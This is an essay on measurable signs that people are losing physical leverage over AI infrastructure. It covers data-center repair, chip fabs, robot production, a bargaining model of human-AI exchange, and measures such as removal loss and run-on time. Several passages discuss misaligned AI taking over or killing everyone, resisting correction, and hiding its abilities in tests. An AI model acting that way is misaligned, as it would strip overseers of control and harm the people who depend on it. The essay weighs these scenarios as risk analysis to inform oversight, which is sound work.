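# Measurable signs that people are losing physical leverage over AI infrastructure

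## Why AI still depends on people's physical work

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The leading models run on thousands of computers in data centers, which are warehouse-like buildings with heavy cooling and electrical equipment. People make these computers, put up the buildings and fix whatever breaks. This gives people physical leverage over AI systems, meaning the power that comes from being able to withhold work or materials the systems need. Robots and automated factories may reduce that leverage, perhaps so gradually that nobody notices when it is gone. This is why there is interest in signposts, which are quantities that people can observe now and whose changes would show that physical leverage is shrinking.

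### From the server to the mine

When a company trains a model on 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, something is nearly always broken. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each of the 100,000 links between servers and network switches lasted five years (about 43,800 hours) on average, the first would fail in under half an hour. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta put the interval between failures of any kind at 18 minutes. In a smaller Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, most often through faults in the GPUs' memory.

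Training can recover from some failures without anyone doing physical work. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same machines from those that require a hardware reset, a repair or a replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of a 256-GPU system found that restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Meta's software can also find a faulty server, stop using it and continue on the others.

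Removing a failed server from a cluster doesn't repair it, so the number of working machines falls until somebody fixes it in person. IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If a cluster lost that share of its working machines each month and nobody repaired them, about 54% to 78% would still work after a year. This estimate is crude and probably pessimistic, since some failures would not be permanent, but it suggests that server failures alone would shrink a cluster over months if the technicians left.

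The technicians' work is fiddly. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, described the routine in Microsoft's data centers for repairing a network link that keeps dropping out. Software issues a repair ticket, and a technician pulls out the transceiver (a small plug-in module that, on fiber links, converts between electrical signals and light), waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical fiber, inspecting each channel separately. One cable may hold eight or more channels. If that fails, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, which usually means laying fiber in the trunks beside and above the racks, and finally the network card or switch. Most repairs took days, and urgent ones took hours.

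The same Microsoft team built prototype robots for reseating and cleaning, but not for laying fiber, and Microsoft describes the self-maintaining data center as a goal. Companies are still hiring people to do this work. One advertisement on a jobs board, Duke Capital Partners' *Data Center Operations Technician*, is for someone to rack servers, swap network gear and repair fiber links. Such people are hard to find. Hale (2026) reported in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* that half of the US technician vacancies had been advertised for more than a month.

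A data center's building needs maintenance as well as its servers. Baxtel's *Beyond the Machines* explains that power engineers look after the switchgear, battery banks and standby generators, and *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) lists replacing the backup batteries and generators as routine maintenance. A lack of staff can cause problems much faster here than at the server racks. In 2023 a dip in the utility supply tripped the cooling units at a Microsoft Azure site in Australia. There were too few staff on site to restart the units, and an automated system shut servers down to keep them from overheating. The outage was partly a failure of automation, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*, so better software might have prevented it, but without that software the site needed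 people who could reach the cooling units.

Building data centers takes electricians, plumbers and other tradespeople. Google's data center lead spoke of hundreds of thousands of open skilled-trade jobs across the US (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*). Data centers also depend on power plants and the grid, where crews replace worn pumps, valves and transformers and repair lines after storms.

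AI systems also need new chips, both to replace dead ones and to grow in number. These chips come from fabs, factories that make them on silicon wafers. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, covered this link. It was between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics and AI for Understanding AI. Lee supposed that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and that people stay because machines need fixing, sometimes in the middle of the night. Many of these workers know things that no manual contains, such as the settings one particular machine needs to avoid one particular fault. Lee thought that if the whole semiconductor workforce vanished and left its machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. This is a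 guess, and Lee disclaims expertise in the industry, but it points to a dependence on workers' unwritten knowledge that a count of manual tasks would miss.

AI hardware depends on mining. Silicon wafers begin as high-purity quartz, which comes from a few specialised sites, and chips and power equipment need many other minerals. Lee argues that if AI systems need something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't. Cotra guesses that the workforce across all such places is tens of millions of people.

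### What the dependence means for AI risk

Some researchers worry that AI systems with goals at odds with ours might one day kill everyone. As long as the chain above needs people, an AI system that did so would also shut itself down, quickly if the cooling failed and more slowly if it didn't. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) builds on this point to define self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

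This standard requires AI systems to survive and keep growing, so it covers the fabs and the mines. The systems must also be doing the work already, not just be capable of it. An AI system that could run a power plant through robots would fail the test if people still ran all the power plants. Cotra regards this as a merit of the definition, since she expects companies to automate their own production about as fast as they can.

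Cotra acknowledges the main limits of this argument. AI systems might take and keep control of the world while people went on doing the essential physical jobs, under coercion or without understanding what they were part of. AI would still depend on people, but people might have no leverage, because leverage requires that they be able to refuse. One could add that this dependence restrains only a system that needs to keep running to achieve its goals and that understands its own position. Physical dependence is therefore at best one safeguard, and Cotra warns against delaying other safety measures until self-sufficient AI has plainly arrived. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do much of the work, people do occasional tasks, and nobody can say how replaceable the remaining people are.

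### The machines that might do the work

The fixed industrial arm is the oldest kind of robot in wide use. It is bolted to a factory floor and works on parts that are brought to it, so it can't reach a fault on the far side of the building. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a comparison of output across several types of robot from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 570,000 of these arms in 2025. Mobile robots can travel to a fault on wheels, legs or rotors, but most of the 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025 were vacuum cleaners.

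Humanoids are mobile robots with a roughly human shape, so they could in principle use existing doors, ladders and tools. Epoch AI estimated that only about 16,000 were made in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and noted that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count for the first nine months passed 38,000. Few of these robots do anything that AI infrastructure depends on. Over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and recording training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

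Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance, whatever the robot's shape. It's easy to mistake for automation. A teleoperated robot in a data center removes the technician from the room, but a person still operates it and can stop working. Waymo's driverless taxis use a lighter kind of human help. They send questions to remote staff, who choose between possible routes. Waymo told a Los Angeles Times columnist, whose piece ArcaMax carried, that these staff cannot steer the cars. By Waymo's account, then, this is not teleoperation, though the service still relies on people to answer the questions.

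### Two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave her main reason: she expects AI systems to take over AI research first, and that research to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data than today's need. The remaining work would mostly be installing those systems widely and building enough machines for them to operate. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today more because of their software than their bodies, and she expects the shortage of AI chips to push companies hard towards automating fabs.

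Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put a 10 or 20% chance on its never happening. In his experience, physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years before the debate, he had watched Starship's sidewalk robots deliver lunches around George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, which Lee blames on some mixture of engineering, repair work and thin margins. He also points to Waymo, whose driving technology works but will still take years to replace most taxis. He would allow 10 to 20 years for humanoids to go from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to a fleet of 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly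 holds that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work at first.

Lee's examples are a fair warning, but both are consumer services, one with poor margins and the other needing regulators' approval. Cotra replies that the AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, so such barriers should delay it by a couple of years at most. That seems more convincing for a chip company than for a mine or a rural power line, where the owner may have little reason to hurry. For those distant parts of the supply chain, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots becoming available and proving durable.

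The next few years of humanoid shipments might help decide between the two views. Counterpoint Research projected shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If output doubled every year, it would reach 400,000 in 2029, and the total ever made would pass 100 million in 2036, about when Cotra's ten years run out. This assumes that no robot wears out, but Lee worries about wear and imagines a robot going back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. A few more years of doubling, with robots that run for months between repairs, would support Cotra's view, while a plateau or a boom confined to theme parks would support Lee's.

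Other measurements would not settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people keep the rest, perhaps for a very long time. If a fab added more specialised machinery, Cotra would therefore see progress, but it would hardly change Lee's view. A useful indicator has to cover both the work that people still do and the amount that machines have taken over.

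Four proposed indicators try to measure how much AI still depends on people's physical work. The first is the share of data-center technician work that robots do, from reseating a transceiver to replacing a switch. The second is the number of robots that a robot factory produces per worker, which bears on whether robot production could grow without a matching increase in human labor. The third is the number of hours that fabs and power plants run unattended. The fourth is the share of power-line and substation repairs that machines can do without a crew.

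## What leverage over AI infrastructure means

All four indicators measure dependence, but physical leverage also requires that people be able to withhold the work or materials that AI systems need. The coerced workers in Cotra's scenario would therefore have no leverage. A technician also has no leverage if the data center would run just as well without technicians, or if a robot or another technician could replace them immediately. Leverage grows with the size and length of the loss a refusal would cause, and it is easier to use when fewer people have to agree to refuse.

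### Usefulness, jobs, rights and switches

People can be useful without having leverage. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire but still employs a secretary, because his time is worth more when he spends it on deals. The secretary is useful but would gain little by threatening to quit, because the venture capitalist could type his own letters until he hired a replacement.

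Having a job is also different from having leverage, as a dispute at the chipmaker Samsung shows. Membership of one Samsung union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Most of the new members presumably had the same jobs before and after they joined, but now they could stop work together. Some 48,000 of them planned an 18-day strike. The Jakarta Post's *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of 416000 for some stoke concern* (2026) reports that a last-minute deal averted the strike and gave some workers bonuses of around $416,000. Conversely, the owner of a quartz mine may have leverage without working there.

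Having legal authority is also different from having leverage. Kwon (2026) reported in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* that, after the Samsung deal, South Korea's labor ministry issued guidance that bonuses set as a percentage of company profit cannot be the subject of a labor dispute. Samsung's workers can stop the fabs as easily as before, but the guidance weakens their legal grounds for doing so over such bonuses. Conversely, a regulator might have a clear right to halt an AI system but nobody on site who would carry out the order.

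An off switch is more closely related to leverage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as fairly simple technically if they are confined to data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an international off switch as something governments have yet to build. Governments would have to decide who runs the switch and when to use it, and stop hackers or a misaligned AI from using it. Withdrawing work doesn't require building anything, since faults pile up once people stop fixing them. But it is slow, and would be little use against a system that could do its damage in an afternoon. An off switch could stop even a data center that needs no human workers, provided that no machine could turn the power back on. People might therefore keep a working off switch for some time after losing their physical leverage.

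### A bargaining model

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to ask how much leverage people would need to end up at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, AI systems act as if they have goals of their own and are indifferent to people. The model begins by treating all people as one party and all AI systems as the other. The two need not literally negotiate, as long as what each does affects the other.

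The parties divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials, whose total is set to 1. People get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. With people's support, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, meaning its output per unit of resources. Without their support, it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. If θ is 0, the AI produces nothing without people, and if θ is 1, it produces just as much without them.

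Now suppose that the two sides reach no agreement. The AI's fallback is to hold all the resources and work alone, which yields κθ. People may be able to reduce this further, for instance by wrecking equipment. Mohseni writes γ for the cost they can impose, as a fraction of what the AI could make with all the resources and people's full support. The AI is then left with κ(θ − γ). It prefers an agreement only if κ(1 − x) is larger than this, which rearranges to

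x < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is the most that an indifferent AI would concede. It is the sum of the model's two kinds of leverage: the output the AI would lose without people's support (1 − θ) and the damage people could do (γ). Physical leverage here means 1 − θ, while an off switch counts mostly toward γ.

The remaining piece is how much people need. In the functional form that Mohseni uses for calculations, a share x gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which means that people can reach 0.63 with less than the whole stock. The share that gets them there, x_h, satisfies s × x_h = 1, so x_h = 1/s. An indifferent AI will leave people that share only if

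x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, x_h is 1/5. If people also can't harm the AI (γ = 0), exchange can protect them only while θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.5, the AI would give up as much as half the resources, well above the fifth that people need. At θ = 0.9, it would give up at most a tenth, which leaves people with about 62% of their pre-AI payoff. Being able to destroy 15% of the AI's potential output would then be enough to protect them, because 0.1 + 0.15 is more than 0.2. But if the AI's capability doubled while the damage people could do stayed the same in absolute terms, γ would halve to 0.075 and the deal would fail again.

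A larger productivity gain helps people for longer. If s were 50, people would need only a fiftieth of the resources, and exchange could protect them until θ reached 0.98. At θ = 1, exchange could not protect them, because an indifferent AI would lose output on every unit of resources it left to people and get nothing back.

If the condition is met, a protective deal is possible, but the deal the parties strike depends on their relative bargaining power. Suppose s is still 5, a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and people would lose 80% of what they had before AI if talks failed. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would need to concede only that twentieth. People would then get about 35% of their pre-AI payoff, even if θ were 0, meaning the AI depended on them completely. In one scenario that Mohseni computes, s is 3, so the condition holds until θ reaches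 about 0.67. But exchange stops protecting people when θ is about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power rises as well. Mohseni's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but they suggest treating the threshold as an upper limit, because people could lose protection well below it.

Nobody knows the real values of θ, γ or s. The model also treats θ as a single number, whereas a real data center's output would fall over hours or months after its workers left, depending on what broke. Still, the model gives a reason to care how much AI infrastructure depends on people, because a little dependence might not be enough to give them leverage.

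### Why interchangeable workers have so little leverage

People don't bargain as one party, so Mohseni considers several identical groups, any of which could supply an input that the AI needs. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI makes a deal with whichever asks for least. If that group is getting more than it would with no deal, a rival can ask for slightly less and replace it. The payoff falls until the chosen group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning an input that AI systems need and can get only from one group, or from groups acting together.

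A small group of workers can have more leverage than a much larger one if its members are harder to replace. Suppose only a hundred engineers can repair a machine that every advanced fab uses, while a million laborers can do the digging and lifting on data-center sites, and builders need 900,000 of them at any one time. If the engineers walk out, the fabs lose their machines one by one as they break, until somebody else learns the job. There are 10,000 times as many laborers, but if 50,000 of them walk out, the builders can hire replacements from the 100,000 who weren't already working on the sites.

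However, the engineers have to refuse together, just as the laborers do. If thirty of them could keep all the machines running, then they are interchangeable too, and the fab owners could play them off against one another. But coordinating a refusal is much easier among a hundred people, many of whom probably know each other, than among a million. The laborers would also have a chokepoint if more than 100,000 of them refused at once.

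Workers with fairly common skills sometimes have leverage over AI infrastructure. Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a June 2026 strike by the country's ready-mix concrete transport union disrupted construction at major chip sites. Driving a mixer truck presumably takes less training than servicing a chip tool, but building a fab depends on concrete deliveries.

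The Samsung settlement looks like further evidence, since its rewards went mainly to the people who make the scarce product. Kwon reports that memory-chip staff won special bonuses linked to company performance, while staff who make phones, televisions and appliances got a one-off payment of 6 million won, or roughly $4,000. The union's leader had told a rally in April that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit. However, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Samsung defends the gap by pointing to the divisions' different financial results, and the chip business had been doing extraordinarily well. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) put the rise in the company's first-quarter operating profit at roughly 750%. The chip workers' leverage and their division's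 results probably both explain the gap, since a strike costs more when there is more profit to lose. Because the strike never took place, nobody knows how much output it would have stopped.

This matters to anyone who uses the number of workers as a measure of leverage. If machines replaced all million laborers and none of the hundred engineers, the number of workers would fall by 99.99%. AI would still depend on people, but only those hundred engineers could use that dependence as leverage.

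### Whose leverage it is

The hundred engineers' employer may own the spare parts, the service manuals and the contracts with the fabs, which would give it more leverage over chip production than the engineers have. A government could forbid both the employer and the engineers from supplying a particular customer. During the Samsung dispute, talks broke down several times and resumed after the labor minister stepped in to mediate, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

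Automation can move leverage from one group of people to another before it removes human leverage. When a company automates its fab, its workers lose the leverage they had from being able to strike. The company still has leverage over any AI system that needs its chips, so the leverage held by humanity as a whole changes little. But whether the former workers benefit now depends on how the company treats them.

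In an example Mohseni computes, an elite making up 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. The elite stays above its pre-AI standard until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. At θ = 0.5, everyone else stays above theirs only if the AI puts a weight of at least 0.81 on human welfare, leaving at most 0.19 for its own goal. These weights depend on the model's units, and the gap between the groups comes largely from the assumptions that ordinary people bargain from a weaker position and would lose more if bargaining failed. When Mohseni gives them the elite's parameter values, they don't need the AI to put any weight on human welfare at θ = 0.5. The assumptions seem reasonable for people who are easy to replace, but the example doesn't prove that a concentrated chokepoint must leave most people worse off.

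The same worry applies if AI remains a tool and never acquires goals of its own. The other party in the model is then whoever controls the tool, and the question is how much they care about everyone else. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* lists strikes, rebellions, votes and not being around to do the work as things people can do to a system that ignores them. A government or company that could run on AI and robots would have less reason to worry about losing its workers.

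### Whether people could be safe without leverage

One hope is that people will always have valuable work to do, even if AI is better than they are at everything. Smith bases this on comparative advantage. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor produces $200, but the same computing power would produce $2,000 if it did electrical engineering. It is therefore better to have the human see the patient and the AI do the engineering, for a total of $2,200. The argument holds however good AI becomes, as long as computing power is limited in a way that human labor is not.

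Smith qualifies that last condition because people and AI both use energy and land. If the energy and land that support the doctor for an hour could instead run enough extra AI to produce $300, an owner who cared only about output would rather have the energy and land than the doctor's work. Smith compares this to horses, which were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived but took up city land and human attention that had become more valuable elsewhere. He thinks something other than energy limits computing power for now, because the cost of a fab has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He still wants laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

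Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, or that θ is below 1. To be protected, they must add more than the resources they need are worth, and they must be able to charge for it, which again requires a chokepoint. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly objects that the principle leaves open what the jobs would pay, how many there would be and who would get the gains. These replies seem right. Smith's argument also depends on the infrastructure that the signposts are about. If AI systems could build and run fabs by themselves, computing power would be closer to something that can be made from energy and land alone, which is the case that worries Smith.

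Matthew Barnett suggests a different reason for optimism, that an AI that needs nobody might leave people alone. In the comments under his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that people become easier to harm as they lose influence, but that there is also less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers seldom get in the way of anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to act against them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have one. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he adds that groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, and that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution.

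Barnett anticipates the objection that AI systems could harm people without malice, as people harm wild animals by clearing forests and putting up buildings. He doubts that they would, partly because he expects growth to leave enough for everyone. A critic in the same thread argued that AI systems that cared nothing for people could agree among themselves to take what people own, and that people would have less and less to offer in return for being spared.

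Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. But their safety then depends on what the AI wants, because they have no way to insist on being safe. An AI could also hurt them without a war, by outbidding them for land and energy. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI systems will have goals they can finish or goals that more resources would always advance, and measuring leverage can't settle that. People who want to be able to correct AI, as well as live comfortably beside it, face a further difficulty, because even an AI with modest goals has some reason to resist correction unless it cares about people enough to accept it.

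Law might protect people who have nothing to bargain with, as it protects many such people now. Barnett would give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly. He argues that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would do better by trading than by stealing, because theft would risk getting it switched off. That seems plausible while somebody can switch it off. Mohseni answers that law binds an indifferent AI only through the value of continued trade, which disappears as θ approaches 1, or through penalties, which count towards γ. With s at 5 and θ at 1, the penalties would have to deprive the AI of more than a fifth of its potential output, and they would have to grow as it became more capable. If laws still bind an AI after people can no longer punish it, either another AI is enforcing them or the constraint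 is built into the AI itself. In both cases people are relying on alignment, meaning that the enforcing AI cares about them or that the constraint works as they intended. Law could still help during the transition, while people have some leverage left and penalties can add to it.

### When people can't afford to stop

People can also lose leverage by depending on AI. A hospital, a payments network and a power grid might all come to rely on AI systems in the same data centers. Technicians could still walk out and officials could still order a shutdown, but either action would now stop the hospital too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep both its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They suggest keeping independent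 fallback systems, people who remember how to do the work, and tested procedures for switching over.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a legislative clause that requires developers carrying out a full shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The requirement is sensible, but it will give developers more reason to hesitate as more infrastructure comes to run on AI. Samsung is a milder example of the same problem. The company accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, so a strike threatened the whole economy. This helped make the threat of a strike powerful, but it also gave the government a strong reason to prevent one.

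In Mohseni's model, the more people depend on AI, the more they lose if bargaining fails. They may therefore settle for a smaller share even if θ stays the same. An indicator of how much AI needs people would miss this dependence, so a full assessment would also have to estimate how long hospitals, banks and utilities could manage with their AI systems off.

Tests of AI capability would not reveal either kind of dependence. If people cannot impose losses on the AI, capability (κ) cancels out of the leverage condition, because it raises the AI's output with and without people's help in the same proportion. A model could become far better at mathematics and still need just as many technicians, and a more durable robot could raise θ without any new model. Capable systems might also hide their abilities in tests. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its capability,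 particularly how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still requires human work.

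## Measuring what would happen if the people left

One way to measure a system's dependence on people is to estimate what fraction of its output would be lost if everyone who works on it left and nothing else changed. This fraction is the removal loss. It is 100% for a farm that grows nothing without its workers and zero, at least for the first few days, for a website that keeps serving pages without its staff.

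Nobody is going to run this experiment on the chip industry, so a signpost has to be based on something easier to observe than removal loss itself. The share of tasks that machines do can approach 100% without any change in removal loss. That makes it a poor proxy, though it is an obvious choice because companies can count tasks and like to announce progress.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three thresholds that a sector might cross as machines improve. The sector reaches adequacy when its removal loss first drops below 100%, meaning the machines can produce something alone, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when taking away the AI systems would reduce output more than taking away the people. It reaches supremacy when taking away the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A person who defers to a computer on every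 move can still draw against another computer, but anyone trying to win the most games per dollar would leave the person out.

Cotra's main example is farming, which is heavily mechanised but has not reached even adequacy. Tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters do most of the work on a modern farm, and she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work without them, as medieval peasants did. But if the farmers left, the machines would sit idle and yields would fall by 100%, as they would have in the year 1000. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farming depends on both people and machines, so removing either can eliminate nearly all output.

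The removal loss, meaning the share of output that would be lost if people left, seems more useful to track than parity or supremacy. Parity compares this loss with the loss from removing AI systems, but people's leverage depends only on the first. Suppose that removing AI systems from chipmaking would cut output by 95% and removing people would cut it by 90%. Chipmaking would be past parity, yet a walkout by everyone in it would still be ruinous. If removing people would cut output by only 2%, they would have hardly any leverage left, even though the industry had not reached supremacy.

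Cotra would call AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress slowed by less than 25%, though she admits that the figure is arbitrary. Linking such a figure to bargaining theory, which neither she nor Mohseni does, would make it less arbitrary. In Mohseni's model, θ is the fraction of its output that AI keeps without people's support, so the removal loss is 1 − θ, and a 25% loss means θ = 0.75. If people need a fifth of all resources to stay as well off as they were before AI, and have no other leverage, exchange could still protect them at a removal loss of 25% but not at 15%. The removal loss has to be measured for the whole supply chain rather than a single building, because θ covers everything that people supply to AI.

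Cotra points out that adequacy will be hard to spot, because nobody would hand a job to machines that can only just do it. She thinks AI may be close to adequate at AI research. If all human researchers stopped work, she would expect teams of AI agents to get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they could keep going with difficulty. There may be better evidence for physical work, because strikes, storms and staff shortages sometimes keep people away from a site.

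### When the last 1% matters

In his debate with Cotra, Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. This is a good test of whether counting tasks works. He describes a robot bolted to a factory floor and a person who brings it parts or repairs it. Companies would then expand this arrangement. A company that automated 99% of its work and grew a hundredfold would need as many hours of human labor as before.

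The importance of the last 1% of maintenance work depends on what happens when nobody does it. Two hypothetical data centers each have 10,000 servers and need 10,000 hours of maintenance a year, of which robots do 9,900. At the first, people spend the remaining 100 hours replacing failed servers that the robots can't reach, one an hour. If they leave, the site loses 100 servers in a year and its output falls by 1%. At the second, people spend the 100 hours restarting the cooling system after dips in the power supply, which happen about ten times a year. If they leave, the first dip shuts the site down, probably within a couple of months. Both sites are 99% automated, but after a year the removal loss is 1% at the first and 100% at the second.

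Much real work probably lies between these cases, because machines could do the last task badly. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula that can illustrate this. If making something takes n tasks, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that get done, then output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If any task stops, output is zero, and even infinite amounts of all the other tasks could not raise output above the amount of the scarcest one. They call such tasks weak links. With σ at 0.5, a value chosen here only because it makes the arithmetic easy, the formula becomes

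Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ).

Suppose output requires equal amounts of 100 tasks, and people do one of them. When they leave, machines take over that task but work at only a fraction f of the old rate. Output falls to 100/(99 + 1/f) of its former level. The loss is about 1% if the machines work at half the old rate, 8% at a tenth, 50% at a hundredth, and 100% if they can't do the task at all.

Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to industries and whole economies, and nobody has measured σ for a fab or a data center. But the example suggests measuring how well machines would do the remaining human tasks if people stopped doing them. The share of tasks a company has automated doesn't measure this.

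People's leverage can rise even as the share of automated tasks rises. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the tasks they still do more valuable. They also warn that the usual indices of exposure to automation, which add up risk task by task, overstate how many people machines will displace when tasks depend on one another. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on diagnosis. A fab engineer freed from routine checks might likewise spend the time on faults that stop production, and become harder to do without.

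### Run-on time and replacement time

Neither data center in the example would have lost anything on the first day. A removal loss is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how long the people have been gone. If servers failed at the rates IBM saw in its AI clusters and nobody repaired them, the removal loss would be a few percent after a month and up to nearly half after a year.

The same information can be expressed as a run-on time, the length of time a facility would keep working at a stated level after its workers left. The run-on time depends heavily on the level chosen. At IBM's failure rates, a cluster would keep at least 90% of its servers for about two to five months, and at least half of them for one to three years. A cooling failure could end either period much sooner.

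Replacement time is how long it would take to replace the workers who left with machines or other people. A threat to withdraw labor is effective only when run-on time is shorter than replacement time. Otherwise the owner can bring in replacements before production suffers.

Suppose a data center earns $2 million a day. If its technicians walk out, it runs normally for 60 days and then stops. If the owner can find and train replacements in 40 days, the walkout costs no output. If this takes 150 days, the site stands idle for 90 days and loses $180 million. While replacement time is the longer of the two, the loss is

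daily output × (replacement time − run-on time).

Now suppose the owner buys robots that handle routine faults and extend the run-on time from 60 days to 120. A walkout would then leave the site idle for 30 days and cost $60 million. The technicians have lost two-thirds of their leverage, even though the site would still stop without them and the owner may not have dismissed anyone.

Instead of buying robots, the owner might use an AI system that can talk a novice through each repair. If this cuts the replacement time from 150 days to 50, the site never stops, and the technicians lose their leverage even though people still do the repairs. An indicator based on robots would not detect this.

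Something like this may well happen before robots can do the work. Cotra asked Lee about a future where unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do. He thought this would be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. It would matter most for jobs that now take years to learn. Lee guessed that restarting the fabs without their staff might take decades, which implies that the staff would take very long to replace. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of what those workers know, because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. If she is right, fab engineers could become much easier to replace while fabs still need just as many of them.

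Comparing run-on time with replacement time leaves out how long workers can hold out. The technicians in the example would have to go without pay for more than 60 days before the owner lost anything, so a strike might collapse first. The comparison also leaves out that real facilities tend to decline gradually, so losses would start earlier and the owner would have some warning.

Replacement time also depends on who leaves. If one site's technicians strike, the owner can look for technicians elsewhere. If technicians everywhere refuse to work, owners have to train newcomers or build robots. If everybody dies, as in Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, only machines can take over. A data center's replacement time might be weeks in a local strike and infinite if no people were left. Anyone publishing a figure should state which case it refers to.

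### Five questions to ask of an indicator

All four proposed indicators measure something other than removal loss, so it is worth asking the same questions of each.

1. Does it track removal loss? It should change when a site becomes better able to run without people, and stay put when a company adds machines that need the same people as before.
2. Can outsiders observe it? A company probably has the best idea of how long its own sites could run unattended. It also has good reason to keep quiet, since the figure would tell a union how long a strike had to last.
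3. Does it move early enough? Governments can take years to pass a law or agree a treaty. An indicator that moves only after people have lost their leverage would be useful mainly to historians.
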